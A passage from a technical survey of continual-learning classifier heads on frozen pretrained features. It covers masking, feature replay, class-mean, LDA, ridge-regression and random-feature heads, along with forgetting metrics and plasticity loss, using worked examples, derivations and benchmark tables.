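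Removing the offset alone made almost no difference. The ResNet feature vectors had an average length of 26.1, while the offsets mostly stayed between −1 and 1. For a vector of average length, a single update changes a class's score on the same picture $26.1^2 \approx 681$ times as much through the weights as through the offset. Correcting the offsets of a head like this one therefore addresses the smaller part of the problem.

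When trained on all 50 classes of CORe50 at once, CosLayer reached only 53.93% accuracy, against 77.04% for WeightNorm and 76.29% for the ordinary head. A likely reason is that a cosine cannot exceed 1. Even if the correct class scores 1 and the other 49 score 0, softmax gives the correct class a probability of only $e/(e+49)$, about 5%. The gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is therefore almost as large for images the head already classifies correctly as for those it gets wrong.

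### Masking the absent classes

Masking blocks the updates that would lower the scores of old classes. Lesort and colleagues tried single masking, which updates only the vector of the correct class, and group masking, which updates only the vectors of classes in the current batch. Training then resembles training with separate heads, but at test time all classes compete and the learner gets no task label.

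On streams of new classes, the masked heads were always among the best heads trained by gradient descent. Masking alone made even the ordinary linear head work.

Masking protects old vectors from change but does not prevent interference, as the fox example shows. Suppose single masking holds $w_A$ at (2, 0) while softmax still covers both classes. After three steps on C, the head classifies both animals correctly. But $w_C$ keeps growing, and after the fifth step its score on a picture of A is 2.19, higher than A's own score of 2.00. Masking therefore delays this error by three steps. Combining it with normalised vectors prevents the error, because the new vector can no longer grow.

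When the classes stay the same and only the domain changes, masking can do harm. In Lesort and colleagues' test, each of eight tasks showed the same ten object categories against a new background. Most heads learned well, including the ordinary linear one. Every batch can contain every class, so the pushes in the update formula roughly balance. The only three heads that failed completely all used masking. Group masking does nothing here because no class is absent, but single masking removes the pushes that separate one class from another.

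The same weakness appears when the head gets all the data at once, in random order. These are the accuracies on the ten-category version of CORe50, in per cent:

| Head | Without masking | With single masking |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 86.19 | 38.08 |
| WeightNorm | 86.29 | 58.74 |
| CosLayer | 78.76 | 79.56 |

The masked linear head's score also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 28 points. CosLayer is the exception, probably because masking makes it work much like a class-mean classifier, with each class's vector turning towards pictures of that class and nothing pushing it away from pictures of other classes. A class-mean classifier scored 79.61% on the same data, almost the same as the masked CosLayer.

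Anyone choosing masking therefore needs to know what kind of change to expect in the stream. On a CIFAR-100 stream where the changing domain did cause forgetting, accuracy on the first task fell with or without masking. CORe50 cannot be used to measure such losses because its test images have backgrounds that appear in no training task. Lesort and colleagues add that its backgrounds are fairly similar, so the good results there may not carry over to larger changes.

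Real streams may mix both kinds of change. In a stream of 50 tasks, where each task was a single object from a new or familiar category, WeightNorm and masked CosLayer did quite well without stored data. Streaming LDA, which accumulates statistics instead of taking gradient steps, did best.

### Replaying stored features

Replay restores the missing pushes directly. Suppose the learner in the fox example has kept one feature vector of A, (1, 0), and takes a third training step on it. The weights become $w_A=(1.474,-0.790)$ and $w_C=(0.526,0.790)$. A picture of A now scores 1.474 for A and 0.526 for C, and a picture of C scores 0.895 for C and 0.705 for A, so the head classifies both correctly again.

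With a frozen backbone, the learner can store feature vectors instead of images, and the stored vectors never go out of date. How much memory this saves depends on the image size. A ViT-B/16 feature vector holds 768 numbers of four bytes each, or 3,072 bytes. An uncompressed 224-by-224 colour image takes 49 times as much. A 32-by-32 colour image from CIFAR also takes 3,072 bytes, so storing its features instead saves no memory.

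*FETCH* (Weißflog, Protzel and Neubert, 2024) freezes the early layers of a pretrained ResNet and stores their output in a memory balanced across classes. After each task, it discards the old multi-layer head and trains a new one from scratch on the memory alone. Rounding each stored number to one of 8 to 16 levels cut the memory per example by over 85%, with accuracy close to that of uncompressed features. On CIFAR-100, freezing the early layers was always more accurate than storing raw images and retraining the whole network. On CIFAR-10, storing raw images was more accurate when memory was plentiful, because the larger trainable network could then make use of the extra data.

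Retraining the head from scratch on a balanced memory deals with both remaining causes, because there is no old head to overwrite and similar classes are trained together. The head's quality then depends on how well the stored examples represent everything in the stream. Lesort and colleagues tested this by training heads on random subsets of CORe50, which has 50 classes. With a frozen ResNet, a linear head reached 32.80% from 100 examples, 69.03% from 1,000 and 76.29% from the full training set. About 20 examples per class were enough to come within roughly seven points of the full-data result.

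Lanzillotta and colleagues explain why the last few points of accuracy can require so much storage. In their networks, training pulls the stored examples of each class tightly around their average, while the rest of the class stays spread out. Many boundaries then separate the stored examples perfectly, but most of them misclassify some of the examples that were not stored. A frozen backbone prevents this tightening because the feature vectors cannot move. However, 20 stored examples per class still only loosely determine the boundary in the 512-dimensional feature space of Lesort and colleagues' ResNet.

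Streaming LDA loses more accuracy than a linear head when the sample is small, because it has to estimate a whole covariance matrix. In Lesort and colleagues' subset test, it scored 60.14% from 1,000 examples, nine points below the linear head. With the full training set, it scored 78.55% and beat the linear head. LDA can learn from the full set as a stream, without storing any of it.

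## Heads whose result does not depend on the order of the data

Streaming LDA can learn from a full dataset without storing it by keeping running totals, which do not depend on the order in which the data arrives. Several heads work this way, and on a frozen backbone they need no replay, masking or task labels to keep what earlier data contributed.

### Totals instead of steps

Suppose the learner turns each labelled picture into some quantity $s(z_i, y_i)$, keeps only the total

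$$S = \sum_i s(z_i, y_i)$$

and computes the head from $S$. With a frozen backbone, a picture adds the same amount to $S$ whenever it arrives. The same pictures therefore produce the same head whether they come shuffled, sorted by class or in ten tasks. Later pictures add to the total and take nothing away.

With gradient descent, the result can depend on the order of the data because the size of each step depends on the current weights. In the earlier fox and wolf example, two identical wolf pictures moved the weights by different amounts.

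*Learning to Continually Learn with the Bayesian Principle* (2024) cites a theorem from the 1930s about the exponential family, a group of distributions that includes the Gaussian. Only for this family can a summary of fixed size hold all the information in the data about the parameters, however many examples arrive. Neural networks fall outside it, so a network without an ever-growing memory will forget. The heads below meet the theorem's condition because they fit only Gaussians or linear models and leave the harder task of computing features to the backbone.

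### Class means

A class-mean classifier keeps the sum of the feature vectors of each class and the number of pictures behind it. Dividing one by the other gives the class average $\mu_k$. Hayes and Kanan write this as a running update. When a picture $z$ of class $k$ arrives after $c$ others of that class,

$$\mu_k \leftarrow \frac{c\,\mu_k + z}{c+1}$$

The head predicts the class with the nearest average. The squared distance expands to

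$$\lVert z-\mu_k\rVert^2 = \lVert z\rVert^2 - 2\,\mu_k\cdot z + \lVert\mu_k\rVert^2$$

and $\lVert z\rVert^2$ is the same for every class, so the nearest average is the one with the highest score $\mu_k\cdot z - \tfrac12\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2$. This is a linear head with weight vector $\mu_k$ and offset $-\tfrac12\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2$. It has the same form as the trained head that forgot so badly, and only the way of finding the weights differs.

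The nearest-class-mean head has a weakness: it treats all features as equally informative. Suppose the first feature mostly follows the brightness of the picture and has a standard deviation of 3 within each class, while the second follows ear shape and has a standard deviation of only 0.5. Foxes average (5, 1) and wolves (7, 3). A brightly lit fox at (8, 1) has a squared distance of 9 from the fox average and only 1 + 4 = 5 from the wolf average. The head therefore classifies it as a wolf, even though its ear-shape value is exactly the fox average.

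### Streaming LDA

Linear discriminant analysis takes the spread into account. It assumes that the pictures of every class scatter around their average in the same Gaussian pattern, which one shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes. The logarithm of the probability density of $z$ under class $k$ is then, up to a constant,

$$-\tfrac12\,(z-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k)$$

Multiplying this out and dropping the term that all classes share leaves the score

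$$o_k = \mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}z - \tfrac12\,\mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k$$

which is again a linear head, now with weight vector $\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k$. In the example, LDA divides each squared difference by the variance of its feature, 9 for brightness and 0.25 for ears. The bright fox is at 9/9 = 1 from the foxes and at 1/9 + 4/0.25 ≈ 16.1 from the wolves, so the head answers "fox". When two features vary together, the off-diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ keep the head from counting the same evidence twice.

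Early in the stream, the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ cannot be inverted, because some directions have zero variance when there are 2,048 features and fewer than 2,048 pictures. Hayes and Kanan therefore invert $(1-\varepsilon)\Sigma + \varepsilon I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, a correction called shrinkage. Panos and colleagues add $I$ to the covariance unscaled. If $I$ replaces the covariance altogether, LDA becomes the class-mean classifier.

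Hayes and Kanan's version is not exactly order-free. Their class averages are, but they update the covariance after $t$ pictures by

$$\Sigma \leftarrow \frac{t\,\Sigma + \Delta}{t+1}, \qquad \Delta = \frac{t}{t+1}\,(z-\mu_k)(z-\mu_k)^\top$$

where $\mu_k$ is the average before the new picture. The factor $t/(t+1)$ counts all pictures so far. An exact within-class covariance needs $c/(c+1)$, with $c$ counting only pictures of that class. Take a single feature, foxes at 0 and 2, wolves at 5 and 7, and let each average start at the first picture of its class. The squared deviations within the classes really add up to 4. The update gives 5 if the foxes come first and 5.67 if the two animals alternate. Both factors approach 1 as a class grows, so the discrepancy matters little after the first few pictures, and Hayes and Kanan acknowledge that the matrix is "sensitive to class ordering".

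Panos and colleagues remove the problem by storing plain sums: $A=\sum zz^\top$, $b=\sum z$ and the number of pictures $n$. The covariance is then

$$S = \frac{1}{n-1}\Big(A - \frac{1}{n}\,bb^\top\Big)$$

This $S$ measures the spread around the average of all pictures. The spread within classes can be computed from the same kind of totals by subtracting $\sum_k n_k\,\mu_k\mu_k^\top$ from $A$, where $n_k$ is the number of pictures in class $k$.

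Hayes and Kanan tested how the order of the data affects accuracy in practice, using the ten object categories of CORe50, a dataset of short videos. They compared four orderings of the same data. The scores below are accuracies relative to that of a network trained offline on all the data seen so far, averaged over the stream, so a score of 1 means the same accuracy as that network.

| Last layer | Frames shuffled | Sorted by class | Whole videos, classes mixed | Whole videos, sorted by class |
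|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on the stream | 0.975 | 0.340 | 0.916 | 0.341 |
| Streaming LDA | 0.976 | 0.958 | 0.963 | 0.959 |
| Trained offline | 0.979 | 0.954 | 0.966 | 0.955 |

Gradient descent works as well as LDA on shuffled data but collapses when each class comes only once. LDA's scores still vary by up to two points between orderings, but the offline layer's scores vary in the same way. Hayes and Kanan fine-tuned the backbone on the first 1,200 pictures of each ordering before freezing it, so the features differ between orderings.

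### Ridge regression

Ridge regression arrives at a similar head without assuming Gaussians. It gives each picture a target vector $y_i$ with a 1 in the place of the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and looks for the linear map that best reproduces these targets. Let $h_i$ be the input to the head, which for now is just the feature vector, and let $W$ have one column of weights per class. The quantity to minimise is

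$$J(W) = \sum_i \lVert y_i - W^\top h_i\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

where $\lambda > 0$ penalises large weights. The derivative with respect to $W$ is

$$-2\sum_i h_i\,(y_i - W^\top h_i)^\top + 2\lambda W$$

Setting it to zero and collecting the terms in $W$ gives

$$\Big(\sum_i h_ih_i^\top + \lambda I\Big)W = \sum_i h_iy_i^\top$$

With the names $G=\sum_i h_ih_i^\top$ and $C=\sum_i h_iy_i^\top$, the solution is

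$$W = (G+\lambda I)^{-1}C$$

$G$ has no negative eigenvalues, so adding $\lambda I$ makes it invertible and the minimum is unique. The learner needs only the two totals, $G$ and $C$. Column $k$ of $C$ is the sum of the inputs of class $k$, which equals the class average times the number of pictures in the class. When wolves first appear, $C$ gains a column for them. Earlier pictures add nothing to it, which is correct because the "wolf" target for every earlier fox and deer was 0.

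Take the fox at (1, 0) and the wolf at (0.8, 0.6) from before, one picture of each, with $\lambda = 0.1$. The fox adds its own product to $G$ and the wolf adds another:

$$G = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0.64&0.48\\0.48&0.36\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.64&0.48\\0.48&0.36\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

| Pictures so far | Fox weights | Wolf weights |
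|---|---|---|
| Fox | (0.909, 0) | – |
| Fox, then wolf | (0.807, −0.842) | (0.140, 1.158) |
| Wolf | – | (0.727, 0.545) |
| Wolf, then fox | (0.807, −0.842) | (0.140, 1.158) |

Both orders end at the same $W$, although the intermediate heads differ. A fox picture then scores 0.807 for "fox" and 0.140 for "wolf", and a wolf picture has the reverse scores. If 99 more copies of the wolf picture follow, the fox picture still scores 0.783 for "fox" and 0.174 for "wolf", whereas the gradient-trained head misclassified the fox as a wolf after only two wolf pictures.

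Adding the wolf picture changed the fox weights. *SPARCL* (2026) points out that an old class's weights can change even when its column in $C$ stays the same, because all classes share the same inverse matrix. But the new weights are exactly the ones we would get by fitting both pictures together. In the example, the fox weights had to change because the old ones, (0.909, 0), also give the wolf picture a high "fox" score of 0.727.

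The weights can therefore change without any forgetting. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) defines forgetting in terms of a learner's predictions and proves that exact Bayesian learners forget nothing, even though they update their parameters with every observation. The only other rule it identifies with this property ignores new data. Ridge regression counts as an exact Bayesian learner because its $W$ is the mean of the exact posterior for a linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior on the weights.

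The argument also applies to a head that already has useful weights $W_0$ before the stream begins. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) proves that a learner can accumulate the errors of $W_0$ in place of the labels and still obtain the joint ridge solution. $W_0$ must stay fixed throughout, because the errors from all batches must be computed with the same weights to be summed correctly.

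### Why correlated averages are a problem

The averages of different classes often point in nearly the same direction, because all photographs share much of what the backbone measures. In the small example, the cosine between the fox and wolf averages is 0.8, so a classifier that compares angles gives an average fox 1.0 for "fox" and 0.8 for "wolf". A small deviation in one picture can reverse the answer. The ridge head gives the same fox 0.807 and 0.140, which is a much wider gap.

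McDonnell and colleagues explain the gain as decorrelation. If $D$ is a matrix with $D^\top D = G^{-1}$, and $c_k$ is the column of $C$ for class $k$, the ridge score without the penalty becomes

$$h^\top G^{-1}c_k = (Dh)\cdot(Dc_k)$$

The head thus compares a picture with the class sums after a transformation that removes the correlations between features.

On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 kinds of object, the correlations between class averages of ViT-B/16 features were on average more than twice as high as for ImageNet's own photographs. Replacing cosine similarity with the decorrelated score raised accuracy on the training pictures from 64% to 75% and brought the weights much closer to those of a jointly trained linear probe. The 11-point gain measures how much better the head fits the training data. Accuracy on new pictures also rose in the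 paper's other tests, including those with ResNet-50 below.

A drawback compared with LDA is that $C$ contains sums rather than averages, so classes with many pictures tend to score higher. *CIFNet* (2025) adds a small calibration buffer to a ridge head to counter this imbalance. *Spectral-Aware Analytic Class-Incremental Learning for Long-Tailed Distributions* (2026) adapts the ridge head to streams in which a few classes supply most of the pictures.

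### A random layer before the head

All the heads so far draw straight boundaries in feature space. RanPAC, the method of McDonnell and colleagues, keeps the ridge head but changes its input to

$$h = \varphi(R^\top z)$$

Here $R$ is a matrix of random numbers that the learner draws once and never trains, and $\varphi$ is now a nonlinear function applied to each entry, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The layer usually expands the 768 features of ViT-B/16 to 10,000. Because $R$ never changes, the same picture always gives the same $h$, and $G$ and $C$ are still totals that do not depend on the order of the data.

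The nonlinearity is essential. Without it, the score for a class with weights $w$ is

$$w^\top R^\top z = (Rw)^\top z$$

which is just another linear function of the original features. McDonnell and colleagues found that a purely linear random layer did no better than none, even when it was very large. When it reduced the 768 features to 500, it did worse, since it threw information away.

The nonlinearity lets the head respond to combinations of features. Suppose two features are each present (1) or absent (0). Pictures of class A have both or neither, and pictures of class B have exactly one. No straight line separates (0, 0) and (1, 1) from (1, 0) and (0, 1). A random unit with weights (1, −1) outputs 0 and 0 for class A, and 1 and −1 for class B. Squaring turns these into 0, 0, 1 and 1, so any threshold between 0 and 1 separates the classes. In general, squaring $r_1z_1 + r_2z_2$ produces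 the term $2r_1r_2z_1z_2$, which contains the product of the two features.

The 768 features have 295,296 such products, so using all of them directly would require a $G$ with 87 billion entries. McDonnell and colleagues computed the products of only the first 100 features. These products improved accuracy considerably over the raw features, and a random nonlinear layer gave most of the same improvement.

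The layer has to be large because its units are random rather than trained, so it takes many of them before enough happen to compute useful combinations of features. On CIFAR-100 with ViT-B/16, the ridge head alone reached 87.0% accuracy. Adding a random layer lowered this to 71.6% with 100 units and 86.8% with 1,250, but raised it to 88.8% with 10,000. The memory for $G$ grows with the square of the number of units.

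The three heads can be compared directly on the same frozen ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet. CUB contains 200 species of bird, and ImageNet-A consists of photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong. The figures are percentage accuracies after all ten tasks.

| Head | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class means | 61.5 | 43.1 | 25.8 | 55.4 |
| Ridge | 73.3 | 54.8 | 36.6 | 62.7 |
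| Random layer and ridge | 75.5 | 56.5 | 35.5 | 70.9 |

Most of the improvement comes from using $G$. The random layer adds about two points on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R and eight on the bird dataset, but it lowers the result on ImageNet-A by one point.

McDonnell and colleagues also tested whether the order of the data affects the result. The final average accuracy across three random assignments of classes to tasks, each with a new random layer, was identical when all classes had the same number of pictures and nearly identical otherwise. Some of the remaining difference may arise because $A_T$ averages over tasks, so regrouping classes of unequal size changes it even if every prediction stays the same. When they fed CIFAR-100 to the learner as 200 small batches from a gradually shifting set of classes, with no task boundaries, the final accuracy matched that of the ten-task stream.

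Two parts of RanPAC do depend on order. One is $\lambda$, which the learner chooses again after each task by holding out 20% of that task's pictures and trying 17 values from $10^{-8}$ to $10^8$. It has no access to older pictures, so the final $\lambda$ is the value that works best on the last task's held-out pictures. The other is the optional training on the first task. With this training, CIFAR-100 accuracy was 92.4% when the classes were split into five tasks but 90.8% when they were split into twenty, where the first task has only five classes.

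### Kernel LDA and later heads

KLDA, which Momeni and colleagues published in 2025, combines LDA with a kernel. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are, here

$$k(z,z') = \exp\!\big(-\lVert z-z'\rVert^2/2\sigma^2\big)$$

This similarity is 1 for identical feature vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that $\sigma$ controls. Classifiers based on such similarities can draw curved boundaries, but in their exact form they compare each new picture with all stored ones, so the memory they need grows with the stream.

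Random Fourier features avoid this. The usual construction draws random vectors $\omega_j$ from a Gaussian with standard deviation $1/\sigma$ and random offsets $\beta_j$ between 0 and $2\pi$, and computes

$$h_j = \sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(\omega_j\cdot z + \beta_j), \qquad j = 1,\dots,D$$

The dot product of two such vectors equals $k(z,z')$ on average over the random draws. A linear head on $h$ therefore approximates a kernel classifier while keeping its input at a fixed length. Momeni and colleagues use $D = 5{,}000$, store the mean of each class in this space and update one shared covariance matrix. The result does not depend on how the classes are divided into tasks.

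The structure is almost the same as RanPAC's, but with a cosine instead of ReLU and LDA instead of ridge regression. *AnaCP* (2025), which builds on ridge heads, also describes a random projection as acting like a kernel.

Momeni and Liu report that, on four text datasets with the language model BART-base, results improved with each step up in complexity, from class means to LDA to KLDA to the ensemble. Class means already beat the strongest of the earlier continual-learning methods but stayed well below joint fine-tuning, which scored between 88.60% and 95.33%. KLDA left only a small gap to joint fine-tuning for the ensemble to close. The earlier methods' lower scores suggest that they were losing information that the fixed features contained.

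Later work mostly varies the random layer or the kind of label. In *Variance Restoration over Covariance Rank* (2026), each random unit takes only a few features as input, and the layer sets all but its $k$ largest outputs to zero. The learner discards all pictures after each session and keeps only $G$ and $C$. *LoRanPAC* builds on RanPAC's approach and is meant to add theoretical guarantees. *Exemplar-Free Analytic Learning for Multi-Label Audio Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) applies a ridge head to recordings that can have several labels at once. The derivation above also covers this case, since it does not require $y_i$ to contain exactly one 1.

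### What joint fitting does not guarantee

An order-free head matches the same kind of head fitted to all the data at once, but another kind may be more accurate. In the test by Lesort and colleagues on all 50 objects of CORe50, class means reached 71.51%, seven points below streaming LDA on the same features, though neither head forgets to any important degree. Over eight runs on the full training set, the standard deviation was 0.00 points for class means and 0.03 for streaming LDA. The 0.03 is consistent with the slight order-dependence of streaming LDA's covariance update.

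The KLDA ensemble's results on text showed that joint training of the whole network is not always the upper limit. Those results depended on how well a kernel classifier suited the features and how well the fine-tuning went, not on order-independence.

The guarantee also holds only if the features stay exactly fixed. Suppose the backbone changes after the learner has stored the fox at (1, 0), and fox pictures now produce (0.6, 0.8). The ridge head from the example gives them scores of −0.19 for "fox" and 1.01 for "wolf". The learner cannot repair $G$ and $C$ without the old pictures, because it cannot compute each picture's new features from the totals. Lesort and colleagues also note that such heads cannot train the backbone, so the features must come from elsewhere.

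Even with fixed features, rounding errors can make the computed result differ from the exact one when the matrices are large. Because the totals give old and new examples equal weight, these heads adapt poorly if a label's meaning changes.

### Forgetting and a harder choice

An order-free head usually still loses accuracy as new classes are added, and the standard forgetting score counts this loss as forgetting. Suppose a class-mean classifier recognises 95 of 100 fox pictures after the first month, when the only other class is deer. In the second month a wolf class is added, and eight of those 95 pictures are closer to the wolf average than to the fox average, so 87 remain correct. The forgetting score is eight points, although the fox and deer averages have not changed.

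To separate the two effects, Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues (2021), in *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning*, define cumulative accuracy. Let $b_k^t$ be the accuracy after task $t$ on all test pictures from tasks 1 to $k$, with the learner allowed to choose only among the classes of those tasks. Cumulative forgetting is the fall from the best value so far:

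$$f_k^t = \max_{i\le t}\, b_k^i - b_k^t$$

In the example, the learner would have to choose between deer and fox for the old pictures, as it did after the first month. It would again get 95 foxes right, and cumulative forgetting would be zero. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues applied the measure to networks trained with replay and concluded that forgetting was not the main cause of low accuracy in those networks either.

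For class means, cumulative forgetting is always zero once the old classes are complete, because new classes do not change the old scores. In streaming LDA and ridge regression, new classes change the shared matrix, which can improve or worsen the choice between old classes such as deer and fox. A more suitable test for these heads is to compare them with the same head fitted jointly to all the data so far. With the same $\lambda$, a ridge head shows no difference, so any fall in accuracy along the way would have occurred with joint fitting too.

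Accuracy falls further when the new classes are easier to confuse with the old ones. In McDonnell and colleagues' tests, accuracy declined steadily on most datasets but not on VTAB, where each of the five tasks comes from a different domain. They suggest that images from such different domains are rarely confused with one another.

Accuracy on old data can fall even when no classes are added. In CDDB-Hard, images are classified as real or fake, and each of the five tasks brings images from a different source. After the fourth and fifth tasks, RanPAC did worse on images from the third, which McDonnell and colleagues call forgetting. $G$ and $C$ still contained everything the third task had contributed, but a single linear boundary now had to separate real images from fake ones across all five sources. Fitting a head jointly on all the data would have required the same compromise. On DomainNet,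 which contains 345 kinds of object as photographs, sketches, paintings and other types of image, accuracy on each type generally rose as new types were added.

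## Whether a head on fixed features keeps its ability to learn

A head can retain everything it has learned and still be slow to learn anything new. Freezing the backbone removes most of the layers in which a network could lose plasticity, but a head with hidden layers is a small neural network and can also lose plasticity. A head with one linear layer mostly avoids this problem. Heads built from running totals have no trained weights that could become hard to change, but they have difficulty adapting when the meaning of a label changes.

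### How a layer stops learning

*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports training a network with three hidden layers on a sequence of 800 tasks. Every task used the same 60,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with the pixels newly rearranged, so the tasks did not get harder. Accuracy rose at first and then fell steadily. Meanwhile, more and more hidden units died, the weights grew, and the units became more redundant. At a step size of 0.01, up to 25% of the units were dead by the end.

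A hidden unit with weights $u$ and offset $c$ typically outputs $h=\max(0,\,u\cdot z+c)$. Its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\;1[u\cdot z+c>0]\;z$$

If $u\cdot z+c$ is negative for every picture, the bracket is always 0 and training never changes $u$. In a network trained end to end, changes in the layers below can revive such a dead unit if it has some positive weights. On a frozen ResNet-50 the features are fixed, so such a unit in the head's first layer can recover only if new kinds of picture arrive. If its weights and offset are all negative, no picture can revive it, because ResNet-50's features are never negative.

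Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, does not revive the unit either, because $u\cdot z+c$ keeps its sign when $u$ and $c$ shrink together. Random noise can push this value across zero. Consistent with this, Dohare and colleagues found that weight decay alone increased the share of dead units, while shrink-and-perturb, which combines decay with noise, reduced it. The Adam optimiser and dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, both worsened the loss of plasticity.

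*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar trap for redundant units. Two units with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and together compute no more than one unit could.

Growing weights cause a more gradual problem. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) links them to a smaller effective step size. A step of length 0.1 at right angles to a weight vector of length 1 turns the vector by 5.7 degrees. If the vector has grown to length 10, the same step turns it by only 0.6 degrees.

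It is less clear how much abrupt task changes contribute to loss of plasticity. According to *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026), the loss is less of a problem when tasks change gradually. But *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports it even in language models trained on data that did not change over time, so abrupt changes are unlikely to be the whole explanation. In that study, a model with 5 million parameters was affected sooner than one with 27 million.

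### Why one linear layer escapes

In a linear head, the update for class $k$ is proportional to the error $p_k-1[k=y]$ times the feature vector. If the head is wrong about a picture, its weights change, because no hidden unit can switch off and no other trained layer can weaken the signal.

Large weights slow a linear head's learning, but only a little. Suppose a head trains on one picture with a feature vector of length 1, two possible labels, no offsets and a step size of 0.1. Each training step widens the gap between the correct score and the wrong one by $0.2\,(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the head gives the correct label. The gap grows more slowly as $p$ approaches 1, and after 2,500 steps it is about 6.2. If the labels are then swapped, the head is confidently wrong, so $1-p$ is close to 1 and each step closes the gap by almost 0.2. The head gives the new answer after 36 steps.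 If it had trained on the old label for 25,000 steps instead of 2,500, it would need 48.

Lewandowski, Schuurmans and Machado (2024), in *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features*, prove a more general result. The learner takes $T$ steps of gradient descent with step size $\alpha$ on each task, starting from wherever the previous task left it. Let $\delta_\tau$ be the gap between the learner's loss at the end of task $\tau$ and the lowest loss that any linear head could reach on that task. The theorem assumes that each loss is $\mu$-strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards at a rate of at least $\mu$ in every direction, like a bowl without flat valleys. It also assumes that the best weights for every task lie within a distance $D$ of zero. Then

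$$\delta_\tau < \frac{2D}{\alpha T}\cdot\frac{q}{1-q}, \qquad q=(1-\alpha\mu)^T$$

The bound does not depend on how many tasks came before or what they contained.

With $\alpha=\mu=0.1$, $q$ is 0.366 after 100 steps and the bound is about $0.12D$. The bound is $19D$ after 10 steps and $1{,}980D$ after one, so the theorem gives a useful guarantee only if the learner takes enough steps on each task.

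The constants are less reliable than the conclusion. The proof adds up the distances between the solutions of successive tasks, but the published formula leaves out the newest distance. Restoring it replaces the $q$ in the numerator with 1 and raises the bound at 100 steps to $0.32D$. The proof also treats squared distances as plain distances in two places.

The main point still holds. With a suitably small step size, 100 steps shrink the learner's distance to the current solution to at most $\sqrt{0.366}=0.605$ of what it was. The next solution is at most $2D$ away from the current one. So if the learner starts close enough to the first solution, it begins every task at most $2D/(1-0.605)$, or about $5.1D$, from that task's solution, however many tasks came before.

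### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns only the current task. It can hold for a linear head that forgets every earlier task, as the gradient-trained head did in the fox and wolf example.

It also compares the learner with the best linear head, which may itself be poor if no linear boundary separates the classes. A fixed nonlinear layer before the head, such as the random layer in RanPAC, can fix this without risking plasticity, because the only trained layer is still linear.

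With squared error, a linear head's loss can be strongly convex only if the task has at least as many images as features. *On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity* (2026) uses 1,200 images in each of its random-label tasks, which would be too few for the 2,048 features of ResNet-50. Adding weight decay makes the loss strongly convex even with too few images. An advantage of having fewer images than features is that a linear head can reproduce any labels, even random ones, if the images' feature vectors are linearly independent.

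A network can keep fitting its training images from task to task while getting worse at recognising new ones. In *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection*, Razavi Rohani, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a deep linear network, which has several layers but no nonlinearities, on CIFAR-10 images whose class labels they reshuffled for every task. Its training accuracy held up over the tasks, but its test accuracy declined.

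### Linear and nearly linear networks in practice

Lewandowski and colleagues compared linear and ReLU networks on a subset of MNIST that a linear classifier can fit. They created a new task every 100 passes through the data by giving the images new random labels. The ReLU networks learned the first few tasks much faster but eventually did worse than linear networks of the same depth. With random labels on the whole dataset, the linear network could not fit even one task well.

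Their theorem for a single linear layer does not carry over to all linear networks with several layers. They prove a similar result only for networks whose weight matrices are all diagonal, and rely on experiments for the rest. Elsayed and Mahmood saw a deep linear network lose plasticity when it had to average two of its 16 inputs and the relevant pair changed every 200 steps. Its error grew over time. The weights leading out of the last hidden layer had shrunk, and because the gradient for the earlier weights is multiplied by these, the earlier weights became hard to change.

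Dohare and colleagues provide a widely used linear baseline in Continual ImageNet, a long series of tasks in which the learner must tell two ImageNet classes apart. Each task has 1,200 training images and 200 test images, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, and the learner makes 250 passes through the training images. A convolutional network with no frozen layers reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, its accuracy was near or below that of a linear network, which their preprint reports as about 77%.

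This comparison shows how much the deep network lost, but it is not evidence that a linear network keeps its plasticity. The experimenters reset the last layer before each task. As Dohare and colleagues point out, a linear network has no other layer, so it starts afresh every time and cannot get worse. The linear network also works directly on pixels, so its 77% doesn't show how well a linear head could do on pretrained features.

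Several later methods try to give deep networks some of the stability of linear ones. Lewandowski and colleagues replace each hidden unit with a pair that outputs the sine and the cosine of the same input. Near any input, at least one of the two is almost linear. *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (2025) uses a form of dropout to push the network towards linear behaviour.

AdaLin, the method of Razavi Rohani and colleagues, adds a linear term only where a unit has stopped responding. For a unit with the usual nonlinearity $\phi$, the new output is

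$$f(x)=\phi(x)+a\,x\,g(x),\qquad g(x)=\cos\!\Big(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{|\phi'(x)|}{M}\Big)$$

where $M$ is the steepest slope of $\phi$ and $a$ is a number that each unit learns. Where $\phi$ is steep, $g$ is close to 0 and nothing changes. Where $\phi$ is flat, $g$ is close to 1, and the linear term lets a gradient through. With ReLU, the output becomes $ax$ for negative inputs, so the dead unit from the earlier formula could start learning again, provided $a$ is not zero.

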